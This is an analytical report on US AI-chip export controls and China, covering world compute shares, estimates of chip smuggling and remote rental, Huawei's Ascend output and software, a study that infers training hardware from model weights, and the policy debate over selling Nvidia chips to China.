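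Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned a little over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. These estimates rely on company disclosures and outside analysts' work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, so the 71% includes a lot of compute that the five companies rent to others.

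The US share by location (72%) and the five companies' share by ownership (71%) are almost the same by coincidence. The five companies have data centres in many countries, and a chip that Microsoft installs in Ireland counts towards the 71% but not the 72%. Chips that other American companies own in the United States count towards the 72% but not the 71%. One of those companies, Elon Musk's xAI, had about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

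The two figures for China are harder to reconcile, but smuggling may explain much of the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. That was between 5% and 6% of the world's total of about 22 million, close to the ownership figure. Adding Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents raises China's share to about 8.5%.

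The rest of the difference could come from dates and coverage. The location figure adds up new supply through June 2026, while the ownership figure describes a stock about six months earlier. The ownership estimates also build on Epoch's sales data. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* explains that these data cover five large designers, of which only Huawei is Chinese. Four other Chinese designers, including Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon, accounted for 19% of the chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to IDC. Their chips are generally weaker, but leaving them out would make China's share look somewhat too small.

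| Measure | United States | China | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New compute, by location | 72% | About 10% | 2022 to June 2026 |
| Compute, by owner | 71% (five companies) | A little over 5% | About the end of 2025 |
| Performance of known AI supercomputers | About 75% | About 15% | 2025 |

The last row comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled public data on more than 500 systems. The dataset probably covers only 10% to 20% of all AI supercomputer capacity, so China's higher share there may reflect which systems became public. Federal Reserve staff (2026) also used Epoch's data on computing clusters and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because China publishes little about its infrastructure. All the sources show the United States with several times as much compute as China, but they differ on whether it has five times as much or ten.

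### How much of the gap did the controls cause?

The United States received about three-fifths of new AI compute in 2022. The first broad controls came in October of that year, after most of the year's chips had reached their buyers, so the restrictions did not create American companies' large advantage.

There is little good evidence for earlier years. Epoch's sales data begin in 2022, and only for Nvidia. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* goes back to 2019, but its coverage is so limited that a country's share could change considerably depending on whether the owner of one large machine announced it.

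The later increase in the US share is also hard to attribute simply to the controls, because the share stayed between 60% and 63% through 2024, more than two years after the first rule. Legal sales of the H800 and then the H20 may explain some of this delay, since they let Chinese companies keep buying. The share rose in 2025, when the US government stopped H20 sales for three months and Beijing then discouraged purchases. But American technology companies were also rapidly raising their spending on data centres, which could have increased the US share without any change in the rules.

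Differences in capital explain a large part of the gap in compute. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimates that Chinese companies will invest about $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026 and puts data-centre investment in the United States at about $800 billion, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The American figure is almost six times the Chinese one, and the United States has received about seven times as much compute as China since 2022. The two investment categories do not match exactly, but small mismatches would not change the ratio much.

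Chinese companies may also find it hard to keep increasing their spending. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu (the money left after operating costs and investment) fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Five large American technology companies increased their net borrowing from $90 billion in all of 2025 to $163 billion in the first half of 2026. Chinese AI companies rely more on selling shares and on bank loans, and state funds and related institutions supply about a quarter of direct investment in the industry.

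The gap in revenue is wider than the gap in investment. Epoch found that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) puts the totals at $11 billion and $105 billion a year. These totals somewhat overstate the gap because the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover what customers pay for access to their models, as 张 points out in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. Both companies also earn money from AI through advertising and other services.

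Much of the revenue gap has causes other than a chip shortage, such as the low price of Chinese subscriptions. The standard plan for MiniMax's video generator costs as little as 55 yuan, about $8, while ChatGPT's Plus plan starts at $20. About 6% of the people who used MiniMax's apps in the first nine months of 2025 paid for them, close to ChatGPT's 5%, so the lower price seems to matter more than a greater reluctance to pay.

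Chinese developers also often publish their models' weights, so other companies can run the same model and charge less. Zhipu released one such model in August 2026 and at first handled 88% of the model's use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Twenty days later, Zhipu's share was 22%, although total use of the model had grown.

A developer with too few chips has to turn customers away or offer a slower service, which leaves it less money to buy more chips. The controls may therefore have reduced Chinese revenue as well as compute, so it would be wrong to treat all of the difference in income as a separate cause.

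Chinese orders for the H200 show that the controls held back purchases that companies could afford. IFP reports that Chinese buyers had ordered more than two million by January 2026. At $27,000 each, they would cost about $54 billion, or nearly two-fifths of Rhodium's estimate for the year's investment. Each H200 has the same rated processing power as an H100, so filling the orders would have roughly doubled the compute China had at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Some orders may have been inflated, since buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need.

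IFP estimates that the United States had roughly 75% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 16 million H100-equivalents. If China had received two million H200s and the United States had lost as many H100-equivalents to make room for them, the United States would still have had a little under four times as much compute as China. It actually had closer to nine times as much. By these rough numbers, capital and demand explain why the United States has a large lead, and the controls may have more than doubled it.

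That comparison depends on a single hypothetical sale. It leaves out what Chinese companies would have bought between 2022 and 2025 without restrictions, and the possibility that they would have invested less in domestic chips. A full estimate would need to model how Chinese spending responds to the price and quality of available chips.

### Smuggling

Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute. It is also three times the computing power of the H20s that China imported legally between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the April 2025 ban, which Epoch puts at about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Counting only legal sales would therefore exaggerate how much the controls reduced China's compute.

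Epoch made its estimate in two ways. The first started with indictments and press investigations into chips that had left the legal supply chain. The known cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up almost 90% of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other comes from a Bloomberg investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that appeared to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported.

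Epoch then reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China, and increased it because investigators probably miss most smuggling. The largest source of uncertainty is the detection rate, the share of diversion that has come to light. Epoch's median assumption is about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. It based the median partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be a good guide to chip smuggling. This approach gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

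The second approach started with the market inside China, where selling these chips is not illegal. Epoch used press reports and an earlier study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) to estimate the likely number of sellers and how many chips each might sell in a year, then multiplied the two. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After allowing for chips that users had imported without a dealer, it got a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

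Epoch's final estimate is a weighted average of the two, with more weight on the first because court documents give specific quantities. Averaging random draws from two uncertain estimates narrows the combined range, which is reasonable if their errors are mostly independent. But both approaches rely on some of the same investigations, and the same chips can appear in both, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

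Two other estimates are similar. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But ChinaTalk's estimate starts from the CNAS figure, and Epoch took much of its market model from the same CNAS study, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

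Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the $3.2 billion difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that difference would buy servers with the computing power of about 180,000 H100s.

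Such discrepancies can also have innocent causes. Two countries may classify a product differently, and goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may be missing from one country's export figures. The Malaysian gap is therefore weaker evidence of smuggling than a traced shipment. But smuggling would leave this pattern, because an exporter has a reason to hide a restricted shipment from Malaysian customs, while the Chinese importer has little reason to hide it from Chinese customs.

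The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* reports that Malaysian authorities have linked at least five cases to one smuggling syndicate, with seizures worth more than 100 million ringgit (about $24 million) in total. That is less than 1% of the gap in the trade figures, although at least two of the seizures were in 2026, after the period the trade data cover.

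An allegation from November 2026 could raise the estimates. According to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, the technology publication The Information alleged that a network of companies, which it linked to Megaspeed, had helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion into China. Epoch's table of cases attributes only about 50,000 missing chips to Megaspeed. Reuters could not verify the allegation, and some of the chips may already be in Epoch's total under other cases or may have moved after 2025.

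It is not clear whether smuggling has continued at the same rate. Prosecutors have disrupted several large operations, and Chinese companies had less reason to pay smugglers once the US began to license H200 sales to China. But China's import limits kept most of those H200s out, and Blackwell chips remain illegal to ship there. Blackwell chips made up about half of Epoch's smuggling estimate for 2025, when total smuggling was roughly three times the 2024 level.

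### Renting abroad

Epoch's smuggling estimate leaves out remote access, which was generally legal until the November 2026 rule. Nobody had to publish how much computing power they rented to Chinese customers, so remote access is the least certain part of China's compute.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, counting legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips that Chinese companies use remotely. It named remote access and smuggling as the two main reasons the estimate could be wrong, and described the figure as reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

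A companion ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute China's AI services and training runs would need, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The match offers limited reassurance because the total depends heavily on the share of chips assumed to be in use. The author calculated that Chinese AI needed about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that only 20% of all Chinese chips were in use at any given time. He considered 10% to 30% plausible, and the total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

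Epoch's figures suggest that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents within its borders at the end of 2025. Subtracting this from ChinaTalk's total would leave about 900,000 that Chinese companies used abroad. But the two totals are based on different assumptions about smuggling and domestic production, and the uncertainty in each is larger than the difference between them.

The result also looks high compared with the supply. If about 18% of the world's compute was outside the United States and China, that was roughly 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Chinese companies would have had to rent almost a quarter of it, competing with European, Japanese and Gulf customers. The figure is less implausible because they could also rent chips in the United States.

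A single remote-access project can provide a significant amount of compute. ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 rented B200s in Malaysia would have the rated processing power of about 82,000 H100s, which is about an eighth of Epoch's median estimate for all compute smuggled through 2025. Public records rarely show where a company trained a given model, although researchers have tried to infer the hardware from the finished model's weights.

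If the November rule works, it will change who uses this computing power without moving the chips. A Malaysian data centre that loses its Chinese customers will still have its servers and will look for new customers, much as A and C take over B's chips in the first case of the worked example. American developers could rent some of the capacity, so the United States might gain compute even though its share by location stayed the same.

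Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (The Rakyat Post, *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*, 2026). If the pause lasts, local companies in those countries will lose new chips, as will any Chinese tenants. Those chips are most likely to go to American buyers, who already have large unfilled orders.

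## Does a restriction move developers onto different hardware?

Chinese AI companies buy far more domestic chips than they did in 2022, but most of their leading open models still show signs of being developed with Nvidia hardware. Domestic chips have made more progress in inference than in training. US controls give Chinese companies a reason to switch to domestic chips, but they also restrict the memory and chipmaking machines that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, needs to supply those chips.

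### How losing Nvidia could help Huawei

When developers who have lost access to Nvidia's chips buy from a local designer, their orders pay for a better chip, and their engineers find faults by running large models on the hardware. As the designer fixes those faults, switching becomes easier for the next customer. Developers who have already switched may keep buying local chips even if the restriction ends.

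In a study of Huawei's chip production, Epoch AI calls this a flywheel and notes that Nvidia gained much of its software advantage the same way, by working closely with leading AI companies. Chinese developers might share even more with Huawei than American ones do with Nvidia, because many already publish their models and want a strong domestic supplier. Epoch AI thinks the process is at an early stage.

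Market shares have moved as this argument predicts. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market before the controls at 90%. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that it had fallen to 50%. Beijing has since pressed companies to buy domestic chips, which also pushes Nvidia's share down.

Huawei has also invested heavily in factories. Its spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. But the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, so the company had a reason to build factories before Chinese AI developers lost access to Nvidia's best chips.

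Epoch assumes that Huawei's newest chip for memory-heavy work, the Ascend 950DT, costs about $20,000 and that Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000. The B300 does 6.75 times as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers, so a buyer would need about $135,000 worth of 950DTs to match its speed. A restriction would therefore have to more than triple the B300's price in China before the 950DT became cheaper for the same amount of this arithmetic.

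The comparison is much closer for memory speed. The B300 moves data only twice as fast as the 950DT, so two of Huawei's chips match it for the same $40,000. So Huawei can already compete for inference work that spends most of its time fetching data from memory, at least before counting the costs of electricity and adapting the buyer's software.

### The cost of leaving CUDA

Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a collection of software tools that Nvidia has been improving for more than fifteen years. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. Most AI researchers write their models in PyTorch, a framework that can run on top of either, so they can change chips without rewriting everything, though they still have to replace the fast routines underneath PyTorch and rework the code that divides a model among thousands of processors.

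Developers who have tried CANN complain of bugs, crashes and poor documentation, according to Blablová and Rahman. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help move their training code. Code that works may still run slowly. On paper, Huawei's previous flagship, the Ascend 910C, can do about three-quarters as many 16-bit operations per second as the H100, but in DeepSeek's tests it reached about 60% of the H100's performance.

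Software can make a larger difference than a new generation of chips. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens (short pieces of text) per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. CANN's weaknesses could leave much of the computing power that Huawei's customers pay for unused, but improvements to CANN could raise the output of chips already in use.

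Huawei is trying to make it easier for developers to switch to its chips. The Ascend 950 supports the style of parallel programming that CUDA is based on, and Huawei has published many of CANN's components so that outside programmers can fix them. It has also worked to make its chips compatible with PyTorch and other common tools.

Much of the work of switching to Ascend chips is done only once, because code adapted for one chip can run on a thousand more, which favours large buyers. But chips from Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba need their own software work, so a more varied Chinese market divides engineers who might otherwise all be improving CANN, Huawei's software for Ascend. If a restriction encourages many domestic designers at once, each one's software may improve more slowly.

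### What limits Huawei's output

Even a developer willing to switch may not be able to get enough Ascend chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines and has to use older equipment. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's Rubin chips use. A larger share of SMIC's chips are also defective. Blablová and Rahman cite reported yields below 50%, against 90% for TSMC's equivalent process.

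Memory is an even tighter limit. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have enough capacity for millions of Ascend processors in 2026, but thought China would make only enough HBM to complete between 250,000 and 300,000 910Cs. They noted that in trade talks China had asked the United States to relax its HBM controls but had not asked for more access to TSMC or lithography machines, which suggests that Chinese officials saw the same bottleneck.

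Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about five times as many. The main reason is that Huawei designed one version of its new chip, the 950PR, to work without HBM. The 950PR uses slower, more plentiful memory and is meant for the first stage of inference, when the chip reads the user's request and does a lot of calculation on each piece of data. Huawei also had some foreign HBM left in stock.

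| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column combines Epoch's production estimates with the chips' published speeds, and its total is close to Epoch's own figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips as Huawei, each with more than six times the rated computing power. Huawei's output, measured in computing power, would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei.

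This estimate is uncertain, particularly the part that depends on smuggled high-bandwidth memory. Epoch inferred the amount smuggled from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the result highly speculative. But smuggled memory accounts for only a small part of the total, so a large error there would not change the comparison with Nvidia much.

Huawei is a minor chip producer by world standards, but its 2026 output would increase the compute already in China by almost half, so it can matter a great deal to Chinese developers.

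Until recently, Huawei's Ascend chips also depended on the supply chain they were meant to replace. A teardown of the 910C found processor silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million pieces of processor silicon from TSMC in violation of US rules. Chinese buyers also acquired 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, including seven million that Samsung shipped in the month between the US announcing its memory controls and enforcing them. Chinese developers that moved from Nvidia to Huawei in 2025 were therefore often still using silicon made by TSMC.

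Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips, while a comparable Nvidia rack connects 72, and Huawei plans to ship a system with 8,192 chips by the end of 2026. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed. Huawei's larger system has eight groups of 16 racks, with 64 chips in each rack, and data slows down as it passes between these levels. The design suits models that divide their work among many small specialised parts, but Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how well the system performs overall.

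### The forecast to 2030

China's memory makers are expanding quickly, but Nvidia's chips are improving as well. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and will pair each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power. Together, these would give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much total computing power as Huawei can produce with Chinese HBM. By 2028, Nvidia's lead in memory should shrink to 11 times while its lead in computing power per gigabyte grows to about nine times, so its total lead would still be around 100 times.

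Huawei would make just under one million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion.

In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, China's capacity to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grows eighteenfold from the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. This would be 12% to 18% of Nvidia's likely output in 2028, which will probably have grown further by 2030.

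In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of processor silicon, which would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. It is trying the method on phone chips first and expects to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030. Epoch expects Nvidia to ship stacked processors in 2028, made with a much denser process, and concludes that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

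Forecasts this far ahead depend on chipmakers keeping roughly to their announced designs. Huawei's use of slower memory has already made the 2025 forecast for 2026 look too low, and it could do the same to later forecasts. But the gap is so large that even several such surprises would leave Huawei well behind.

### Training on one chip, serving on another

News that a Chinese model "runs on Huawei" usually means that Huawei's chips can perform inference with the finished model, which may have been trained on other chips. Training is harder to move to new hardware because thousands of chips must work together for weeks, and a fault in one can interrupt the rest. For inference, a company can divide its users among many small groups of chips and use a different type in each.

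Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that more than 90% had been trained on Western hardware. The first language model reported to have been trained without Western hardware was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, in January 2024. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training.

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent a team of engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues also attribute a delay in DeepSeek's next model to Huawei's chips. They found that DeepSeek still generated most of its output on Western hardware as of September 2025.

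DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, several weeks of early access to its V4 model, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Huawei announced that its Ascend systems could run both versions of the model. AESOP Academy (2026) described V4 as the first DeepSeek model for which Huawei's chips were a main deployment platform. Huawei's announcement shows that the company had prepared well for inference, but not how much of DeepSeek's traffic its chips carry.

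A US official gave a different account of V4's training. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (February 2026) quoted the official as saying that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government got this information. DeepSeek may therefore have trained V4 on banned American chips and then optimised it for Chinese ones.

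Zhipu has moved further onto Huawei's hardware than most developers. In January 2026, it said it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on that hardware. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and recorded only one notable developer, Zhipu, as using Huawei's Ascend chips for training. But more than 40% of these models had no public indication of their training hardware, so other developers may have used Ascend chips without saying so.

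The Information reported in September 2025 that Alibaba had begun training smaller models on its own T-Head chips but still used Nvidia's for its most advanced ones. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, Meituan, a food delivery company, says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on AI chips it had developed itself.

Some Chinese developers also still use or recommend Nvidia hardware for inference. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* covers a ByteDance advertisement for an expert to improve the company's main inference system with CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, although another ByteDance advertisement concerns mixing different kinds of chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 Nvidia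 H20s for running its large Kimi K3 model.

### Reading the hardware from a model's weights

The best public evidence on training hardware comes from a study of the models themselves. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published it on 12 November 2026. He found patterns that match Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, all released since April 2026. The patterns in earlier models from the same companies match Nvidia's Hopper generation.

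The method relies on how software sets a model's weights before training. The software fills them with seemingly random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. The chip divides this work among thousands of parallel workers, and the number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip has. In DePue's simplified example, which Kasanmascheff reports in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, one worker out of 48 fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 workers the same numbers land in positions 1, 41 and 81.

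Training changes most of these numbers but barely changes others. For instance, any weights for symbols that never appeared in the training data stay close to their starting values. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seeds and chip layouts for ones that would reproduce the numbers that had barely changed, then tested the best candidates on weights he had left out of the search.

DePue also repeated the process on real chips. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while an H100 could not. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that for the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. A rented GB200, another Blackwell product, reproduced all 13 surviving rows that he tested in Kimi K3.

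The matches are very unlikely to be due to chance. In a search of this size, DePue expected the best accidental match to be about 8 standard deviations from the average random result. The strongest matches for the six models were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations away.

DePue tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. But 24 is a small sample, and a method that was wrong for one model in ten would still have about an 8% chance of getting all 24 right. The exact matches on physical chips are stronger evidence for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 than this test is for the other four models.

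AMD's MI300X is the only alternative that DePue identified. It normally uses 304 processing units, but an operator can configure it to produce the same layout as a Blackwell chip. He ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash based on small differences in the numbers, and considers it very unlikely for the other models. Exporting the MI300X to China also requires a US licence, so access to it would be no less surprising.

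A larger uncertainty is whether the model was trained on the same type of chip that generated its first weights. A developer could generate the weights on a Blackwell chip and do the rest on something else. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes the study as saying that the evidence "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training." But developers usually create the first weights on the cluster where they are about to start training, so Blackwell training is the simplest explanation.

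The weights can't show where the chips were or who owned them. Mahadik points out in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that Chinese companies could have used the chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia. The US government says that Moonshot acquired servers with Blackwell chips and used others in Thailand.

DePue estimated that the five largest training runs needed about 12,000 Blackwell chips, including 4,500 for Kimi K3 and 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These estimates depend on assumptions about the amount of training data and chip efficiency, and the authors have little confidence in them.

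Outside checks are still limited. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the results, but he does not name them. Soha reports that the public code came with data for only five sets of weights, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips by 14 November.

The latest models the study examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun match Nvidia's Hopper chips. This suggests that Zhipu still relied on Nvidia for at least some of its language models. It doesn't contradict the claim about GLM-Image, because a company can use different chips for different models. The method works only on models with published weights, so it can't be used on the models that Alibaba and others keep private.

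Since 2024, the companies with Blackwell matches have mainly moved from one Nvidia generation to the next. They got better Nvidia chips through smuggling or rental, so they did not have to train on Huawei's. Leakage therefore weakens both the limit on compute and the pressure to switch hardware.

### Variety without a restriction

American developers have also adopted hardware from several designers, although no government stopped them from buying Nvidia's. Google has used its own TPUs since 2015 and trains its Gemini models on them. Anthropic uses Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and in October 2025 it announced a plan to use up to one million TPUs. These companies wanted cheaper computing and a supplier other than Nvidia, especially when Nvidia's chips were hard to get.

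Chinese companies have the same reasons. Alibaba and Baidu run large cloud businesses, as Google and Amazon do, and both were designing AI chips before October 2022. Some of the variety in China would have developed without US controls, so Nvidia's falling share can't by itself measure the controls' effect.

If Chinese developers had been able to buy Nvidia's chips freely, they probably would not have tried to train R2 on Ascend and would have run less of their inference on Huawei's chips. Chinese companies' large orders for the H200 suggest that many of them had turned to domestic chips out of necessity and would have bought Nvidia's again if Beijing had let them.

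An American company that moves from Nvidia chips to TPUs still relies on TSMC's supply chain, but a Chinese company that moves to an Ascend chip with Chinese silicon and memory does not. A restriction may therefore have a modest effect on the number of chip designs in use and a larger one on the number of independent supply chains.

### Two earlier refusals

In 2015 the US government refused to let Intel sell processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the world's fastest. The next year another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with 40,960 processors designed in China. People often cite TaihuLight as proof that the refusal backfired.

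The programme that produced TaihuLight was under way well before the refusal, since China had already built a supercomputer with earlier Sunway processors in 2011. Tianhe-2 is a better test of the refusal's effect. Its operators had planned to reach about 100 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) with Intel's chips around 2015. The refusal led them to replace Intel's accelerators with a Chinese design, the Matrix-2000, though they kept Intel's ordinary processors. The upgraded machine did not reach its new speed of about 61 petaflops, up from 34, until 2018.

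India had a similar experience in the 1980s. The United States refused to sell it a powerful Cray supercomputer and offered a weaker model for weather forecasting. In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, which completed the PARAM 8000 in 1991. The machine connected many small processors called transputers, which India imported from the British chipmaker Inmos.

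Neither case led to a large commercial chip industry. The Sunway processors mainly served Chinese research centres and had few commercial customers. India's centre sold some machines abroad and still builds supercomputers, but its PARAM Siddhi-AI system of 2020 uses Nvidia's chips. A government can pay for one prestigious machine with little concern for price, but an industry needs repeat customers and software that people outside the project can use.

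Huawei has more scale and commercial demand than those programmes had. Its expected output for 2026 is more than 35 times the number of processors in TaihuLight, and it sells to companies that serve paying users. The earlier cases show that a country denied hardware can build a substitute, but they are a poor guide to how far an industry can go with large commercial demand. They also involved no effort comparable to the current one to deny a country memory and chipmaking machines.

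### Would selling more Nvidia chips hold Huawei back?

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a shortage of American chips will lead China to invest more in its own. Huawei's phones and network equipment are already common in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. If its AI chips become nearly as good as Nvidia's, customers there might choose Huawei for their data centres too. The article therefore recommends selling China capable American chips, though not the best ones. Nvidia's Huang has made a similar case, and described China as "right behind us".

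Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also describes the controls as a catalyst for China's chip industry. But neither article estimates how many more chips Huawei makes because of the controls, and that number matters more than whether the effect exists.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues that Huawei is not a serious competitor because it can't make enough chips. The Institute for Progress also holds that supply rather than demand limits Huawei. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, a ban on Nvidia's chips would bring it more orders than it can fill, and allowing Nvidia to sell in China would take few sales from it.

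McGuire tested his argument with what he called very aggressive assumptions, including that Huawei would make 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and two million in 2026. Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI both put Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000, so the first assumption was not aggressive. His conclusion still holds, because even on those assumptions he expected Huawei to produce only about 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, which is close to Epoch's current estimate.

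The disagreement is partly about two different controls. A ban on Nvidia's finished chips raises demand for Huawei's, while a ban on HBM and lithography machines reduces the number Huawei can make. For now, the limits on supply outweigh the extra demand. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM to match China's advanced processor capacity. They forecast that the lack of HBM would cut this to about 300,000.

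Demand today can still affect supply later. A memory maker that expects years of orders from Huawei can build factories that open in 2029, and a designer with steady customers can improve its software while it waits for more memory. If Chinese HBM production grows as fast as Epoch expects, Huawei could fill many more orders by 2028, and competition from Nvidia would then reduce its sales more. The case for selling American chips to slow Huawei down is therefore stronger for the late 2020s than for 2026.

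The answer also depends on what Beijing would do. The Chinese government has invested $2 billion in CXMT, the country's main memory chip maker, and has discouraged purchases of American chips even when Washington allowed them. US policy has reversed several times, so Beijing would be unlikely to stop supporting Huawei just because Nvidia had permission to sell for another year. If more American chips were available, private companies might spend less on Huawei's Ascend chips, but the state could replace much of that money.

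Another objection to the controls is that lost sales leave US chipmakers with less money for research. McGuire notes that Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls, so the potential loss is large. But as long as Nvidia can use its wafers and memory to make chips for other customers, it keeps most of the revenue.

Nvidia's loss of sales in China could become serious if demand elsewhere weakened and the company had factory capacity to spare. Even now, Chinese engineers who spend their time repairing CANN are not finding faults in CUDA or writing new tools for it, and sales to other buyers don't make up for that lost work.

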